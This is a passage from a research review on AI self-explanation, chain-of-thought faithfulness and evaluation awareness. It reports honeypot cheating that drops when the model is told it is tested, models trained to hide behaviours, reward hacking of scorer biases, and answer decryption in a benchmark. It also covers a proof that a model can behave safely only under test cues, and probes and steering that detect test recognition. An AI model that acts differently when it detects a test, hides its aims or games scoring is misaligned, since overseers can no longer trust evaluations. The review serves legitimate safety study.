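CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, which has about fifty times as many parameters. The larger model ran its own investigations, so it could not have improved by learning from a stronger one.

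They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not covered. In one test, a user asks whether the writer of an online post behaved badly and adds an opinion. In the other, an exam question contains a cue, such as a professor's preferred answer. In every case, the model had given the answer the hint favoured, and it then had to say whether removing the hint would change that answer. The table shows how often each model said yes. A good predictor says yes often when the hint mattered and rarely when it did not.

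| Model answering | Opinion, hint mattered | Opinion, hint did not matter | Exam, hint mattered | Exam, hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
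| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

The smaller model had at first answered yes to nearly everything, but it learned to discriminate, especially on the opinion test. The larger model still missed 89 per cent of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict. Its AUROC was better than these answers suggest, so part of its problem is that its threshold for answering yes is too high. The exam results should be treated with some caution. Hints that made no difference were more likely to point to the correct answer, so a model could do fairly well by judging whether the hinted answer was right.

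Both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer that a hint favoured, the larger model became better at mentioning the hint only when it had affected the answer. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. On the CHIVE claims, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

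### Adapters that make a model describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their general habits instead of the causes of a particular response. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The same adapter can be attached to a new version of the model whose habits nobody has described.

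They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An investigating agent with the adapter made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and at least one was right 59 per cent of the time. The success rate was 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that uses a model's internals. In this test, asking an adapted model about itself therefore worked better than reading its activations.

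The adapter also produces many false reports, as it tends to attribute the behaviours it was trained to describe to models that lack them. It did worse on habits the model already had before the adapter's training, reporting two of them 8 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when researchers added the same habits afterwards. In a model trained to exploit the biases of its scoring system, it revealed 16 of 52 specific habits but never the aim behind them.

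Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information the model already has. In a smaller model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They do not claim this is introspection in a strict sense.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many models write out reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, so it is not a post-hoc explanation, but it can still leave out or misstate what determined the answer.

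Researchers usually test a model's explanations by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. When the hint was a user's stated opinion, the overall rate was 53.9 per cent. These rates depend partly on the classifier that decides what counts as an acknowledgement.

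CHIVE also finds unfaithful reasoning that nobody planted. Asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for explanations. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question in which at most two details differed, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

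gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, it removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20 per cent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and the result was similar when predictors saw the written reasoning instead of the explanation.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

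Some predictions fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to faithfulness tests that rely on a single run, because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for Qwen3-32B. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8 per cent, while the measured gain was 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

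CHIVE is less encouraging, because explanations from untrained models did not help predict its results. The tasks may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a fixed set of features, while CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour in long, varied conversations.

Faithful reasoning may still be of little use to someone checking it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a panel of three models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The panel saw the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, but its verdicts matched only 42 per cent of human labels. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53 per cent. In a second study, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed an answer, but so could a rule based only on the final answer, so the reasoning may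 have added nothing to the monitor's accuracy.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests of faithfulness, Google DeepMind does not systematically report any in its safety reports, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

### Access to internal states or knowledge of behaviour

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have *privileged access*, meaning that it uses information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. It may instead have learned how it tends to behave, which an outside observer could also learn. To distinguish the two, researchers usually train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

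Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself, and trained the other model on the same claims. In both cases, the other model did as well as the one the claims described. The improvement from CHIVE training therefore looks like better knowledge of behaviour, although more data might have revealed an advantage for a model trained on claims about itself.

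Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find an advantage for self-explanation. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features in Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the results of activation patching, and to predict how removing part of a prompt would change Llama's answer. Llama generally explained itself better than other models explained it, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. It scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing new features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B.

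But Llama 3 8B, an older model from the same family, scored 77.0 on the same features. Each model received the activation as input, so a model with similar internal representations had an advantage in interpreting it. A model could have this advantage without access to its own current state. The advantage doesn't explain the result for removing part of a prompt, because the models received only text in that test. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models and do not know why their result differs.

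Mayne and colleagues compared a model's explanations of its own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Self-explanations had a higher gain in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some privileged access to their own internal states, but the other models' explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent as much gain, so most of what made the explanations useful did not require that access.

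Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* how easily knowledge available to an outsider can be mistaken for introspection. In one version of a task from an earlier study, Gemma 3 27B predicted which of three groups a measure of its own activations would fall into, and was right 48 per cent of the time. A simple classifier given only the embeddings of two names from the question was right 57 per cent of the time.

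They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as internal states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could reliably detect tampering without representing anything about itself.

This objection applies to the best-known positive result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey steered Claude models towards a concept, and the models sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an intervention in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. These models may have detected only that something was unusual. The Claude models were not available for the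 same test.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation shared by a model's decision and its report of that decision. In the addition example, the features for the rough sum and the last digit would have to contribute to both the answer and the explanation. A researcher could suppress the last-digit features while the model explains itself and check whether the explanation changes. If the model still describes carrying the 1, those features probably don't contribute to the explanation.

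## Whether a model registers that it is being tested

In the hint experiments, a detail of the prompt changed a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. A sign that the prompt is a test can do the same. If a model detects such signs and acts differently because of them, the test measures only how it behaves when tested. *Evaluation awareness* is the usual name for a model's ability to tell tests from real use, whether or not its output mentions the difference.

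*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that tempts an AI agent to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment.

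Recognising a test can also inflate a score directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

### Asking 37 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the first task, each model read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment (real use). The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Within a model family, training a model to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07.

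Test questions often have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options, so a model could do fairly well on this task by recognising that layout. To check for this, Nayan and colleagues used a data set from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) that separates a prompt's layout from its purpose. It includes ordinary chatbot requests that a language model has rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational lines taken from a benchmark.

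On this set, Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both classified more than 90 per cent of the real benchmark questions correctly but almost none of the rewritten requests, so their answers mostly tracked the format. The highest score on this set, 0.622, came from a model with one billion parameters. Models that small were near chance on the transcripts, so this score may be partly luck.

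Another task had 400 questions, half from test-like and half from deployment-like situations, and asked the model which kind of situation it was in. Neutral paraphrases significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models. The average change was only 5 percentage points, and accuracy rose in some models, so the paraphrases weakened detection in the 13 models but didn't eliminate it.

### What the probes recovered

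Nayan and colleagues also trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. On the questions from the last task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.86. It used one layer of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose average across all layers was 0.56. Across the 36 models they probed, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose each best layer by its score on the test questions.

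A different probe, trained on Gemma 2 9B, kept an AUROC of 0.98 or above even when three rewrites of the questions reduced the model's accuracy from 57.5 per cent to as little as 33.8 per cent. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrites make the model's answers worse but leave its internal representation intact.

A simpler reading is that the probe is detecting differences in wording between the two kinds of question, since these three rewrites keep that wording and add a standard passage before or after each question. Two of the passages also state that the model is being tested. With the shorter of these, Gemma's accuracy fell by 57 points on deployment questions and rose by 27.5 points on test questions, as expected if it had simply answered according to the added sentence. The paper's tables don't include probe scores for the neutral paraphrases, which would have been a fairer comparison.

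Devbunova used Llama 3.1 8B to test whether a probe of this kind tracks format. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Lines from a dialogue benchmark | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
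| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe, trained in the usual way, had learned to detect the layout. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing the layout barely affected the probe.

Devbunova takes the second probe's success as evidence that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt once format no longer reveals it. But the four collections come from different sources, and one language model wrote all the rewritten requests, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little that would mark it as a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluations, although a probe that detected tests in general should have identified some of them.

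Nayan and colleagues ran their own probes on Devbunova's data. Their probes scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layers of ten Gemma models, so format probably does not account for the whole signal. But when they broke down the smallest model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, no single feature closely matched the probe's direction, and most of the features that differed between tests and real use responded to formatting.

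The measures were also largely unrelated, with only one of the 15 correlations between them significant. A model's skill at classifying the transcripts did not predict its score on the format-controlled set (−0.18) or the strength of its probe signal (−0.11). Noise in the individual measures would also lower these correlations, but a single score for evaluation awareness clearly leaves out a lot.

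### Steering a model towards "test"

Nayan and colleagues tested whether the signal affects behaviour by steering models along the direction that separates test prompts from deployment prompts. Steering at one layer hardly changed anything. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, and repeated the experiment with a random direction of matching size. The last two columns of the table show how often the model called a transcript an evaluation.

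| Steering | AUROC | Real evaluations | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Learned direction, towards "evaluation" | 0.552 | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Random direction, same sign | 0.685 | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Learned direction, towards "deployment" | 0.601 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Random direction, opposite sign | 0.608 | 84.9% | 78.6% |

The paper reports that random controls reproduced none of the effects. That holds for steering towards "evaluation", but when steering away from it, the random direction reduced the AUROC almost as much as the learned direction did. Part of the loss of discrimination could therefore come from any disturbance of that size. The evidence is better for the effect on the model's bias, because the learned direction shifted the model's readiness to answer "evaluation" up or down as intended, and by more than the random direction did.

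On 200 harmful requests, steering towards "evaluation" increased the share that the model complied with by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" reduced it by the same amount. The random control for the "evaluation" steering reduced the share by 2.5 points. The model behaved worse when steered towards "evaluation", so a recognisable test might understate how safe it is. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they register a test. A third experiment is hard to interpret, because the paper reports near-perfect discrimination and also says that the model labelled every deployment prompt an evaluation.

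Changing the prompt also gave mixed results. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0 per cent. It fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only because they were being tested, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Both may instead have made the models more careful.

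### Two agents that pass the same test

More testing does not necessarily help, as Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows with a short proof. A test regime E is a fixed procedure that can produce a finite set of interactions. At each step i, the tester supplies an observation oᵢ and the model takes an action aᵢ. The model may also respond to a cue z, such as the layout of the prompt, that is more common in tests than elsewhere. If h stands for everything that happened before a step, the probability of a complete record is

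P(record) = Σ_z P(z | E) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | h) · π(aᵢ | h, oᵢ, z),

where π is the model's policy, the probability that it takes each action.

The first two factors come from the test and are the same for every model. Suppose two models have the same policy for every history and cue that the test can produce. The third factor is then also the same, so both models produce every possible record with the same probability. Any rule for turning records into verdicts must therefore pass them equally often, and collecting more records from the same regime cannot distinguish them.

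Santos-Grueiro gives an example with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One avoids the lava everywhere. The other also tries to take as few steps as possible, and follows the safe path only when it detects guardrails. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. The table shows how often each agent failed in 100,000 episodes.

| Agent | Test | Deployment |
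|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent must fail in nearly every layout without guardrails. It only has to respond to something that tests happen to contain, so it needs no concept of a test. A third agent in the paper has no hidden aim and just relies on the guardrails to find its way. Santos-Grueiro points out that this kind of fragility can't be told apart from a deliberate switch of policy using only outputs from within the test.

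The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, one of which is that two models agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere. It does not show how often training produces such pairs, and knowing how a model was trained could make one candidate far more plausible than the other. Santos-Grueiro says that the result does not make behavioural tests useless, and that passing one is not a sign of deception. The proof also requires exact agreement, because enough records would separate two models that differed even slightly during the test.

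### Changing the test, or changing the model

Testing under a wider range of conditions can distinguish the two agents. If the tester draws layouts from deployment, the second agent fails about 48 per cent of the time, and five layouts expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.516⁵, or 96 per cent. But it is hard to know which conditions to change, because adding layouts without guardrails would not catch an agent that responds to some other cue.

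A more general approach is to make tests resemble real use. Let R be the regime (test or deployment, equally likely) and Z everything the model can observe. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between what the model observes and the regime, measured here with natural logarithms. If the guardrails are the only difference between the regimes, I is 0.216 and V can be at most 0.66. If 90 per cent of deployment layouts had guardrails, the limit would fall to 0.27. When nothing distinguishes a test from deployment, V is zero, whatever the model is like inside. A developer could therefore learn a good deal from outputs alone by testing on realistic material. A small V can still hide a rare disaster, though, since an action that occurs once in a million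 conversations hardly affects it.

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording the model's internal states as well as its outputs, which would distinguish two models whose states differ during the test. In the lava example, one agent's activations might carry information about guardrails that the other's do not. But the theorem also applies to this larger record, so two models whose recorded states and outputs both match remain indistinguishable. A difference in states may also be irrelevant to safety, since an agent could register the guardrails without using that information.

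An intervention goes further because it creates situations the test did not contain. A researcher could remove the representation of guardrails while the agent crosses a test layout, and see whether it heads for the lava. Safety audits that only observe a model can miss what an intervention would reveal. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that a model can pass both output tests and a fixed probe, yet prove fragile under intervention. They offer this as an existence proof, not an estimate of how common such models are.

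### Internal readings in system cards

Developers publish reports called system cards about new models. In its October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results for three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had often written that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also registered tests that it did not mention, and did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

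More recent cards also report what interpretability tools find inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for individual turns in the behavioural audit. In 6.5 per cent of turns, the activations suggested that the model had registered that it was being tested, but the output did not mention it. The output mentioned it in 1.1 per cent, and another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Someone who read only the transcripts would have missed most of the apparent cases.

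In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. It added that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, gives a more specific measurement, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the tools' readings show no sign that the model recognised the test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the recognition is not connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the recognition to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of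 transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.2 may have registered a test in more than 43 per cent of transcripts, because those in which it did so without any visible consequence score lower. Nor are 43 per cent of the audit results necessarily wrong, since the choice affected might be trivial and the recognition might have made the model's behaviour better or worse. cheema mainly criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

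The score also depends on a claim about causes, which similar tools rarely identified in the tests with prompt edits.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. In the honeypot experiment, its cheating rate fell by 27 percentage points when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so at least one kind of behaviour can depend heavily on whether the model is told about the test. But telling a model that it is in a benchmark is different from leaving it to work that out, and the audit covers many behaviours besides cheating.

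Anthropic could get a more direct estimate by repeating the audit while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, and comparing the results with those from suppressing a random direction. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes related experiments that inhibit such representations and examine the effects in honeypot scenarios and longer audits.
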